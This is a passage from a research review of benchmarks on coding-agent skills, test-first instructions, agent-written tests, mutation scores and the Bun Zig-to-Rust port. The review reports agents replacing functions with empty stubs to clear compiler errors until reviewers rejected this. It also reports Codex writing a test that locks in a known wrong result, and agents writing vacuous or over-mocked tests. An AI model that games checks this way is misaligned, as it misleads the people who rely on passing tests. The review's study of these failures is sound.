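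Among the 118 pairs of runs with the largest losses, the tests reported a missing or misplaced file in 39 of the runs with a skill and in none of the runs without one. This difference is partly due to how the pairs were selected, because a pair counts as a large loss only if the run without the skill did much better. Still, a third of the large losses is a large share for one kind of mistake, and a skill author can prevent it by leaving out fixed paths that a task might override.

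### An irrelevant skill of equal length

A skill also makes the prompt longer, which might distract a model whatever the text is about. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, separated the effect of length from that of content by testing 31 public web-development skills on 50 projects, each a series of 20 tasks that build on one another. They ran each project with no skill, with a suitable skill, and with an irrelevant skill almost exactly as long as the suitable one.

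The score is the share of tasks that the agent passes within two attempts. The change in score from no skill to the irrelevant skill estimates the effect of length, and the change from the irrelevant skill to the suitable one estimates the effect of content. Their sum is the total effect. The table gives averages in percentage points over 117 suitable pairs of skill and project, each run three times.

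| Model | Total effect | From length | From content | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 394% |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 74% |

Yang and Fan conclude that length distracted Sonnet 4 and Qwen, while content misled DeepSeek and GPT-5.1. The conclusion about length is better supported, because the length effects for Sonnet 4 and Qwen are statistically significant. The content effects are only about one point, and Sonnet 4's average varied by around four points between repetitions of the same condition.

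The measured token use is also higher than a typical user would see, because the experiment put the skill into every prompt, whereas harnesses normally load a skill only when a task needs it. DeepSeek's figure looks especially high because its runs without a skill often failed early and so used few tokens.

The losses were most consistent on easy tasks, where suitable skills lowered the score by 4.0 to 10.7 points depending on the model. In one project, Sonnet 4 had to build a form headed "Create Blog". It gave the submit button the same words, and the test failed because it matched both the heading and the button. Without a skill, Sonnet 4 renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. With the skill, it followed advice that a button should name its action and chose "Create Blog Post". The test still matched both elements, so it failed again and the project ended there.

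A user might well prefer "Create Blog Post". The skill lost points because its advice conflicted with how the test searched the page, so a lower score here doesn't necessarily mean a worse website.

Yang and Fan also tested which parts of a skill help, by taking five pairs in which the skill had helped and removing one part at a time. Rules about what to avoid contributed 3.1 points on average, rules about what to do contributed nothing, and code examples subtracted 0.7 points. The examples raised DeepSeek's score by 8.3 points and lowered Sonnet 4's by 15.3. They also used the most input tokens of any part, about 34,000 per run.

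This weakly supports Osmani's practice of listing mistakes and excuses. The 3.1-point effect is statistically significant only when the analysis counts each task separately, not when it compares whole projects, and tasks in the same project depend on each other. Vincent found that prohibitions could backfire when the problem was the shape of an agent's output, so the value of such rules probably depends on the mistake they address.

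### Why SkillsBench found a large gain

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. All 18 combinations of harness and model tested improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Han and colleagues | Yang and Fan | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 980 requirements written from the skills | 1,000 web-development tasks | 87 expert tasks in eight domains |
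| Skills | 98 from a marketplace | 31 from well-known public collections | Chosen by experts for each task |
| How the agent got the skill | A command loaded it | It was in every prompt | The agent had to find and open it |
| Average effect, in points | +0.3 | −4.2 to −1.3 | +16.6 |

The low starting score doesn't explain the difference. In SkillsBench, skills closed about a quarter of the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one. In SWE-Skills-Bench, they closed 0.3 points of a 23.4-point gap, or about 1.5 percent. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because Li and colleagues counted only full passes, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

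The choice of tasks explains more. Contributors submitted 400 candidates, and the reviewers rejected those on which results with and without skills did not measurably differ. The average therefore describes tasks on which a skill makes some difference. A developer who installs a random skill will mostly work on tasks that Li and colleagues would have rejected.

The gain also varied by subject. Skills raised the pass rate by 28.8 points in natural science but by 11.6 in software engineering, the second-smallest gain of the eight domains. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because models have already learned more about programming than about tasks such as processing scientific signals. The software figure comes from only 16 tasks, but it is far above the gains on the other two benchmarks.

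The skills held things that an agent couldn't easily work out, such as tested scripts, reliable data sources and the exact file format a checker expects. The pass rate rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the ten tasks that gained most, which account for nearly half of the benchmark's total gain. In one of these tasks, detecting network intrusions, no agent succeeded without the skill, while 81.5 percent of attempts succeeded with it.

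Li and colleagues didn't test an irrelevant skill of equal length, so they can't rule out that some of the gain came from having more text. This explanation seems unlikely, because extra text either had no effect or did harm in the web-development study. Li and colleagues also found that skills of standard length raised the pass rate by 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7.

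In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, agents that wrote their own skills and then used them scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents without skills. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong.

Even expert-chosen skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because the skill prescribed a procedure that was too heavy for the task or that the agent couldn't debug. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, reran the benchmark with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B in three harnesses. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others.

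Choosing a skill by topic doesn't solve this. For tasks that need a single skill, Cheng and colleagues compared the benchmark's own skill and the five marketplace skills that a search ranked as most relevant. In 23 percent of cases, a lower-ranked skill did better than the top-ranked one. Ranking the same candidates by whether they covered the operations a task required raised the top-ranked skill's pass rate by 4 to 6 points.

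### Skills written by senior engineers

Public skills vary in quality, so skills written by experts might provide a fairer test. For *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked six senior software-quality engineers, each with six to ten years of experience, to write and refine a set together. The 17 skills covered general working methods and knowledge about particular kinds of bug.

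Agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the skills for two jobs, writing tests to expose 108 real bugs in Java projects and deciding which of 500 bug reports from a company's review tool were genuine. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed bugs and false alarms.

| Job and harness | No skills | Engineers' skills |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, OpenHands | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Writing tests, mini-SWE-agent | 0.28 | 0.26 |
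| Judging reports, OpenHands | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Judging reports, mini-SWE-agent | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The skills doubled the score of the agent that wrote tests badly and slightly lowered the score of the stronger agent. Yang and colleagues explain that much of the advice, such as trying boundary values, was generic and that the stronger agent followed it even without the skills. The skills also raised token use by 26.8 percent.

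The engineers' skills were a baseline for the researchers' own method, which builds skills from records of an agent's failures and scored higher in all four rows. Researchers have little reason to perfect a baseline, but these engineers were experienced and worked on familiar kinds of tasks, so the small gains suggest that expertise alone doesn't make a skill effective.

The wording of individual rules may matter more. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new versions of real skills on requests where a newly added rule applied. One such rule was an instruction to read a project index at a particular path. With the old version, none of 80 answers from 16 models mentioned the file. With the new version, 43 did.

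When agents carried out such tasks in full, the new rule raised the correctness of the finished work by about ten percentage points, as judged by people who didn't know which version the agent had used. Most of the benefit came from rules that gave a command or path missing from the old version, which fits the viper case and supports Odell's view that a good skill contains something the model lacks. These effects apply only to requests that need the rule. The agents included Claude Sonnet 4.5 but none of the newest models.

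### Knowledge skills and process skills

These benchmarks mainly test knowledge skills, which teach a particular library, framework or file format. Most of the skills in SWE-Skills-Bench cover a library or tool, and Yang and Fan chose theirs to match the technology each project used. The collections by Osmani and Vincent focus on process skills, which teach a way of working, such as writing the test first or getting a review before release. The benchmark results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent writes better code when a skill makes it plan, test and review.

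Two of the 98 skills in SWE-Skills-Bench teach test-first development. The springboot-tdd skill combines it with advice on Spring Boot, a Java framework.

| Skill | Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | Codex, Kimi-K2.6 | Claude Code, Kimi-K2.6 | Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tdd-workflow | +0.3 | −1.8 | +13.0 | −3.4 | +2.1 |
| springboot-tdd | 0.0 | −15.7 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −4.0 |

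None of these figures is statistically significant. With the same model, tdd-workflow gained 13 points in one harness and lost 1.8 in the other. Both averages depend mostly on a single large value. With ten requirements and one run of each, they are compatible with the skill helping, hurting or having no effect.

The two kinds of skill also overlap. *Demystifying Agent Skills* classified how skills affected agents' runs and found that they kept the agent to a procedure 65.7 percent of the time and supplied explicit knowledge only 4.5 percent of the time. The vitest skill worked this way. It is nominally about a testing tool, but it helped by getting the agent to install and run the tool. Skills still raised the overall success rate in the paper only slightly, from 59.1 percent to 61.9 percent.

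### Trials of process skills

*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) compared three whole skill collections with a plain agent loop that had basic tools for reading and writing files. All were tested on 100 tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The collections were Vincent's Superpowers; Agent-Skills, which the paper describes as a collection of specialized tools and skills and which may be Osmani's; and the authors' own Agent-Rigor, which requires a plan before any code.

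| Setup | Process score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Rigor | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Superpowers | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Plain loop | 0.40 | 0.64 |

All three collections had better outcomes than the plain loop, which is the most encouraging result so far for process skills. But Superpowers and Agent-Skills didn't raise the process score, which measures planning, testing and recovery from errors. If they helped, it apparently wasn't by instilling the discipline they are meant to teach. Within each setup, tasks with better process scores didn't reliably have better outcomes either.

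The process score is open to question. One part of it penalizes careful reading by dividing the number of files an agent changed by the number it read or changed, so an agent that reads nine files before editing one gets 0.1 out of 1. The authors, who built both Agent-Rigor and the benchmark, also admit that Agent-Rigor's lead in process comes partly from the benchmark's emphasis on planning.

A smaller trial by a developer reached the opposite conclusion about Superpowers. Tran (2026), in *AI Coding Tool Benchmark*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to run nine setups of Claude Code, including one with no additions, on the same three tasks from a company's code. Three language models scored each change on a 20-item list. Superpowers came last, according to *superpower*, the benchmark's page on Vincent's collection. It did worst on the bug fix and below average on tidying code, but slightly above average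 on the new feature.

The ranking could easily change, since it rests on one task of each kind, but it fits the complaint that a full process is too heavy for a small fix. Tran tested Superpowers 5.0.7, and by version 6.3.0 it had a lighter path for limited changes.

That is little evidence for a collection whose page in Anthropic's plugin directory, *Superpowers*, lists 1,009,371 installs. Neither trial can show which part of a collection made the difference, or whether a sentence in the prompt would have worked as well. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a study of an autonomous agent must also establish that the agent chose and used the testing capability it had. A trial that put the same test-first advice into a prompt, a skill and an enforced workflow could show how much of any benefit comes from the advice and how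 much from how it is delivered.

### Newer models

The strongest models in these experiments are from the first half of 2026, and a newer model may already do what a skill describes. The evidence from late 2026 comes from other kinds of work. *Learning by Doing* (2026) built skills from successful runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and gave them to cheaper models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. On banking-service tasks, the cheaper models' pass rates ranged from 13.1 to 46.4 percent without skills and from 21.6 to 52.8 percent with them. Opus 5.5 passed 57.2 percent without skills.

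So skills can still help recent models when a stronger model has worked out the procedure. This doesn't show that the strongest model would gain from a skill, and these skills weren't written to teach general engineering practice.

In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to test eleven models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on four tasks from materials science and biology. Each model will work with no skill, with a suitable skill picked by a person, and with a library of skills from which it must choose. They have no results yet.

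### What the tests don't score

Like SWE-bench Verified, all three large benchmarks score only whether the work passes tests, so a skill that keeps changes small does not score higher for it. Yang and Fan acknowledge that their measures would miss improvements in readability, accessibility and review time.

*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such hidden effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5's session records with and without a skill on the 49 tasks then in SWE-Skills-Bench. The average pass rate rose by only 0.3 points, partly because the model already scored at least 90 percent on 37 of the tasks. But automatic rules identified 522 places where the skill seemed to have changed what the agent did.

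Some of those changes were improvements, such as an added check for an unusual input. A reviewer would object to others, including text copied from the skill that didn't suit the project and files nobody had asked for. Runs with a skill used almost twice as many tokens on average. Each condition ran once, so some of the 522 differences would have appeared without any skill.

The missing measures could therefore count for or against skills. If a skill for a web framework leads an agent to add an unrequested configuration file, the tests still pass, but a colleague has one more file to review.

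## Do test-first instructions and agents' own tests improve reliability?

Skill collections emphasize test-first development more than almost any other practice. An agent that works this way should break less existing code and leave tests that catch later mistakes, and both benefits should be measurable. The two test-first skills in SWE-Skills-Bench had no clear effect, but other studies have examined the practice more closely.

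### Test-first instructions and broken tests

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested an agent on the first 100 issues of SWE-bench Verified and counted how many working tests its changes broke. The agent used Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to run on consumer hardware, and had 15 minutes per issue. The study compared three setups: the agent's default prompt, added instructions to write tests first, and those instructions plus a map of the tests at risk.

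An ordinary program draws up the map by reading the project's Python files and linking each test to the code it may depend on. Each link gets a score,

score = 0.7 × *w* + 0.3 × *c*

where *w* is a weight for the kind of link and *c* is the confidence in it. A test that calls the changed function directly has *w* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, for a score of 0.965. A test that only imports the changed file has *w* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.45, for a score of 0.485. After editing the shop's `total` function, an agent could search the map for that file and run the tests listed next to it.

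The regression rate is the number of broken tests divided by the number that should still pass, added up over every issue for which the agent produced a change.

| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Issues with a change | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Changes that broke a test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Tests that should still pass | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
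| Tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |

The instructions alone therefore appear to have made regressions more common, and the map appears to have removed most of them. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions crowded project code out of a small context, and that the agent attempted bigger fixes without information about which tests to check. They conclude that a small model benefits more from a list of which tests to run than from instructions on how to work.

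### Five issues behind the difference

The three versions had about the same number of changes that broke something, but they differed in how many tests each bad change broke. A single fault can break hundreds of tests, for instance by preventing a file from loading. The paper lists five issues with severe regressions.

| Issue, with its number of tests | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
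|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-13977 (322) | 322 broken | 4 broken | 12 broken |
| astropy-8872 (80) | 80 broken | 80 broken | No change made |
| django-13089 (352) | 4 broken | 352 broken | No change made |
| django-11532 (148) | No change made | 148 broken | No change made |
| django-11299 (103) | No change made | 103 broken | No change made |

Four issues account for 683 of the 799 failures under test-first instructions, and two account for 402 of the 562 under the default prompt. On two of those four issues, the default agent produced nothing and so couldn't break anything. There were 251 failures on these two issues under test-first instructions, more than the total gap of 237 between the two prompts.

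Without the five issues, the rates are 1.84 percent by default (156 of 8,491), 1.59 percent with test-first instructions (112 of 7,035) and 1.74 percent with the map (143 of 8,214). Dropping the worst cases afterwards favors whichever version had the most of them, so these rates aren't better estimates, but they show that the headline result depends on five of the 100 issues. The agent attempted each issue once per version, and the paper reports no significance tests.

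The map's advantage also comes partly from the agent making no change on four of the five issues. Alonso and colleagues think the agent held back because the map showed a high risk, but it could also have run out of time. On astropy-13977, the only one of the five issues where all three versions made a change, test-first instructions without the map did the least damage. In a second experiment, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 25 issues, the agent made changes more often with the map, on 17 issues instead of 10. It resolved 8 issues instead of 6, and neither version broke any tests.

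The paper also reports that cutting the skill's instructions from 107 lines to 20 raised the resolution rate from 12 to 50 percent on a set of ten issues. A single run of ten issues can only give multiples of 10 percent, so the two figures probably come from different sets.

Test-first instructions didn't help this model resolve more issues or reduce the number of changes that broke something. It is unclear whether they made regressions worse, and Alonso and colleagues say that stronger models with longer contexts may not show the effect.

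In all three versions, no change that fixed its issue broke an existing test. A gate that ran the existing tests would therefore have stopped every regression without rejecting any working fix.

### More test files, similar results

Agents also write tests without any test-first instruction. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to see whether these tests help. All runs used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model works only through shell commands. Its default prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves other testing decisions to the model.

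| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file and came within three points of the best model. But the models differ in far more than testing, so the table can't show what testing contributes. Chen and colleagues therefore reran four of the models with changed prompts, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file and the other two not to write any.

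| Model | New instruction | Tasks where behavior changed as asked | Issues resolved, of 500 | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, then 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, then 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317, then 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300, then 291 | −32.9% |

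None of the differences in issues resolved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it gained 27 issues and lost 27 others. Since each prompt ran only once per issue, some of these changes would probably have occurred with an unchanged prompt.

Tests may still be useful despite this result. Both models that stopped writing tests resolved slightly fewer issues, and Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 percentage points. The new prompt banned only new test files, so agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out the code with a quick command. But the savings were large, and a team paying for Kimi K2 Thinking might accept a small loss to halve its input tokens.

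Many of the agents' test files also did little testing. In the five models that wrote enough of them to compare, the files contained about 44,200 statements that print a value and 8,800 assertions, which fail automatically if a condition is false. In the shop, the difference would be:

```python
print(total([40, 60]))
assert total([40, 60]) == 100
```

While an agent is working, the first line helps it understand the code. But if a later change breaks the function, the line still runs without raising an error and prints a wrong number that perhaps nobody reads.

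### What one issue can't measure

SWE-bench measures whether the agent fixed one issue, so adding a good test may not improve the agent's score. Suppose the agent fixes the shop's crash correctly and adds a test for an order without a discount code. The fix would have been just as correct without the test. The test becomes useful six months later, when another agent adds a loyalty discount and accidentally brings back the crash, which the test catches.

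The benchmark starts each issue from a fresh copy of the project, so no agent inherits a test that an earlier agent wrote. It still shows how useful inherited tests can be, because the projects' existing tests exposed all 562 failures under TDAD's default prompt.

Based on Chen and colleagues' results, then, a new test file probably won't help much with the current fix. The results don't show whether the file is worth keeping. To find out, researchers would have to let agents change the same project many times, with and without the tests from earlier rounds, and count the regressions. They would also have to account for the work of updating old tests, which agents do poorly.

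### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

A test helps only if it expects the right result. Suppose an agent has written the shop's function so that TEN wrongly reduces the price of goods already on sale. If the agent then writes a test with that function in its context, it may take the expected price from the code. The test would then pass and make the faulty code look correct.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing faulty code affects a model's ability to write tests that detect the fault. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) solved small Python tasks. The researchers kept only faulty solutions that passed at least half of the benchmark's tests, because almost any test would expose a worse one. The model then wrote tests, either in a fresh session with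 only the task description or in a conversation that already contained the faulty code. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written after the code. The gap was statistically significant for all five models. Adding the task description to a prompt that already contained the code barely helped, which suggests the models relied mainly on the code.

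Writing more tests didn't close the gap. Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and had to check its own tests with a series of questions, compared with 4,374 when it saw only the description, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage didn't explain the difference either. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the tests' expected results were at fault, though they didn't check them directly.

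This is the best evidence for writing the test before the code. But most test-first skills don't require a fresh session that never sees the code, and an agent on a real project has to read some existing code to know which functions to call. Osmani's suggestion that a subagent write the test comes closer to that separation. The better method still missed three quarters of the faults, although the researchers had removed the easy ones. The tasks were also far smaller than a typical GitHub issue.

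### Giving the tests to another agent

In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried a similar separation on real issues. A test agent reads the issue and the original code, then writes a test without seeing any attempted fix. An ordinary program checks that the test fails on the original code and then freezes it. A repair agent attempts a fix, receives the test's output and may revise the fix up to five times, but it can't edit the test.

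One issue from the web framework Django required the code to reject a setting of the wrong type. The repair agent's first attempt checked the type only if the setting wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The frozen test included an empty list and failed. The agent then changed its condition to check every supplied setting, and the test passed. An agent that had overlooked empty lists while coding could easily have left them out of its own test too.

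The table gives resolution rates with different sources of tests. SWE-bench Pro is a similar benchmark on which agents score lower.

| Repair agent and benchmark | No separate test | Test by Qwen | Test by GPT-5.6 Sol | The benchmark's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Verified | 81.5% | | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Pro | 61.6% | | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

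The method in the last column can't be used in practice because it relies on tests that also decide the score. It gives a rough idea of how much a better test could add.

Tests helped or hurt the repair agent depending on their quality. GPT-5.6 wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the human fix for 87.8 percent of issues, while Qwen did so for only 22.2 percent. A wrong test can push the repair agent away from a good fix, and Qwen resolved fewer issues with tests written by the same model than with none. After Tao and colleagues trained Qwen to write tests, it wrote tests that met both conditions for 62.2 percent of issues. Those tests raised the untrained repair agent's resolution rate to 64.1 percent.

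*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that build web applications. Test-driven work didn't consistently help Qwen3.5 when the same model had to both write the application and interpret the test failures. Its mistaken verdicts led the developer agent to make unnecessary repairs.

On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's tests added only 0.7 points. Tao and colleagues think one test is too narrow for Pro because its typical issue has three tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified.

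The versions with a separate test also gave the repair agent extra attempts, which could account for some of the gain. The attempts can't account for all of it, since Qwen did worse with bad tests despite having the same extra attempts. A bigger gap is that no version had the repair agent write and freeze its own test. The results are therefore good evidence that accurate tests help when the repair agent can't change them, but weaker evidence that a separate agent has to write them.

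### Tests built on stand-ins

A test can also expect the right result from the wrong thing. Developers often replace a slow or unreliable part of the system with a mock. A test of the shop's checkout, for example, shouldn't charge a real card:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def test_checkout_charges_discounted_price():
    bank = Mock()
    checkout([40, 60], "TEN", bank)
    bank.charge.assert_called_once_with(90)
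```

This mock accepts any call. If the real bank software takes the amount in cents, or if `charge` is now called `pay`, the test still passes but the checkout fails for customers.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26 percent of non-agent commits. These percentages pool all the projects, which can mislead, as it can with pull requests.

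The gap between agents and developers is smaller when they are compared within the same project. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical share was 27 percent for agents and 24 percent for everyone else, a difference the researchers call negligible. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the shares were 36 percent and 28 percent, a difference they call small.

The study also counts mocks without judging whether the test needed them. Kent Beck, whose book popularized test-driven development, has complained of a model choosing a mock "even though the actual object is fine". This problem may be common, but the counts don't show whether it is. They are still a reason for a team that uses agents heavily to check what its new tests mock.

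### Mutation scores

Line coverage can't tell a strong test from a weak one, because a line counts as covered even if no test checks its result. A mutation score, the result of mutation testing, is more demanding. Each small fault planted in the code is a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them fails, crashes or hangs. The score is

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that compile

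Here are four mutants of the shop's corrected function, with the results of two tests.

| Planted fault | Order of 100 without a code | Order of 100 with TEN |
|---|---|---|
| `==` becomes `!=` | Passes | Fails |
| `0.9` becomes `1.9` | Passes | Fails |
| `0.9` becomes `0` | Passes | Fails |
| The whole condition is reversed | Fails | Fails |

The first test alone scores 0.25, and the second scores 1. But the TEN test would also have scored 1 on the original function, which crashed for every customer without a code. The score measures whether tests fail when the code is changed, on the assumption that the original code was correct.

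*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare agents with developers. The researchers, from the company Code Metal, removed the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. A vacuous test (last row) still passes after the researchers replace the code's functions with versions that do nothing.

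| | Claude Code, Opus 5 | Cursor, Grok 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score, all projects | 0.818 | 0.776 | 0.724 | 0.625 |
| Projects under 1,000 lines | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.837 | 0.674 |
| Projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 0.752 | 0.647 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Lines of code covered per test | 2.2 | 3.7 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
| Vacuous tests | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

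Recent agents can write useful tests. All three beat the developers overall, with a close to equal share of vacuous tests. But their lead shrank as projects grew, which matters because most real products are much bigger than 10,000 lines. On the largest projects, Codex fell slightly behind the developers.

The conditions of the comparison also favored the agents. Testing was their whole task, they had no limit on tokens, and they had instructions to cover edge cases and avoid empty assertions. Developers usually write tests alongside other work. An agent fixing a bug does too, so its tests may be weaker than those in the comparison.

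Mutation scores don't show whether a test's expected results are correct. In one recorded run, Codex noticed that a geometry library returned twice the correct area for a circle, then wrote a test that requires the wrong answer, 8π instead of 4π for a circle of radius 2. Codex was following the prompt, which prohibited changes to the code and asked for a test suite that passes. If somebody later corrects the formula, this test will fail and make the correction look like a regression. Pasternak and colleagues found this or a similar problem with expected results in 75 of 675 runs.

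They then gave Codex more detailed instructions: list every source file first, work out expected results independently of the code's output, and measure coverage before stopping. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0 to 73.6 percent and line coverage from 92.2 to 96.4 percent. The gains are small, and the new prompt ran only once per project. Still, a recent model did better work with a written procedure, as Osmani and Vincent would predict.

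### A test suite that existed before the agents started

Agents wrote the tests discussed so far during their work, but people had built up a large test suite for Bun before agents began porting it. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages and bundles code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. In May 2026 he used Claude Code and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

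Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that asking for a rewrite without mistakes and hoping for the best would be a bad way to do the job. His agents worked from a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, and other agents reviewed every change. The agents translated all 1,448 Zig files before they could run any tests. The code didn't compile at first, and at one stage agents dealt with compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stubs. Sumner stopped this by changing the prompt so that reviewers rejected such workarounds.

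Once the new version could run, the agents used the tests to decide what to fix. They ran groups of test files, saved the errors from each failure and fixed the code. Two days after the first full run on the build servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also checked that the tests were really running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. The suite makes nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux alone.

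This worked because Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same files could test both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and Pasternak and colleagues found that agents do this unreliably. When agents translated tests from C++ to Rust, the new tests killed fewer mutants than the originals in 55 percent of projects.

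The agents doing the port wrote an enormous amount of untested code and repaired it afterwards, whereas test-first development, as Osmani and Vincent teach it, means writing one failing test, making it pass and moving on to the next. But as in test-first development, the expected results came from outside the new code, so if an agent misread a Zig function, the misreading couldn't also affect the test for it.

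The test suite wasn't enough on its own. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists an extremely robust test suite as one condition for repeating the rewrite, along with a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Nobody ran a second port without the tests, so we don't know how much they contributed to the success.

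The tests also missed some bugs. The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an agent had set a limit to a placeholder value of 64, with a comment saying that the real value would be set in a later phase, but it never was. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more. Every test had passed, because none of them used that many files.

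A test can also fail because the code has improved. One of Bun's tests required an error when a configuration file contained 25,000 nested tables, because the old version couldn't handle that depth. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. Somebody had to recognize that the code was right and the test was out of date.

Existing tests are unusually useful for a port, because the new program is supposed to do what the old one did. If the shop's owner instead asks for a discount code, the existing tests can show that ordinary orders still cost the same, but they can't check the price of a sale item bought with the code TEN, because nobody has decided yet what that price should be.

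## Do specification and review stages catch errors?

A specification lets the shop's owner settle the price of sale goods before the agent writes any code, and a review lets somebody notice a wrong answer afterwards. Both stages take people's time, so their value depends on how many errors they catch that the agent and the tests would have missed. Few studies have measured this, and most of those on specifications have no proper comparison group.

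### Specifications on GitHub

*Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (Hill, 2026) examined 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Hill identified spec-driven work by signs in the pull request, such as a linked issue, a reference to a specification or design document, or structured requirements in the description. They studied the spec files that tools like Spec Kit produce, so they don't consider Hill's results directly comparable to their own.

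Hill's definition is so broad that a pull request linked to an issue could count as spec-driven even if the issue only reads "checkout crashes" and nobody wrote down what the checkout should do.

Two other differences could distort this comparison. Teams that link every change to an issue may also test and review more, which would make specifications look more useful than they are. Developers may document their riskiest changes most thoroughly, which would make specifications look harmful. Comparing pull requests within one repository would help with the first problem but not the second. The design can show whether documented changes have fewer defects, but not whether the documentation is the reason.

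Claudino and colleagues compared whole projects, the third with the best specs against the third with the worst, so the first problem could affect their results too.

GitHub's records also contain little evidence that anyone approves a spec before the agent starts coding. Agarwal and colleagues collected 5,979 pull requests that changed a spec file, and 81.2 percent of them also changed code. Somebody may have approved the spec earlier in a chat, but a colleague who first saw it in such a pull request was seeing it alongside the finished code, when correcting it took more work.

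### Three teams before and after Spec Kit

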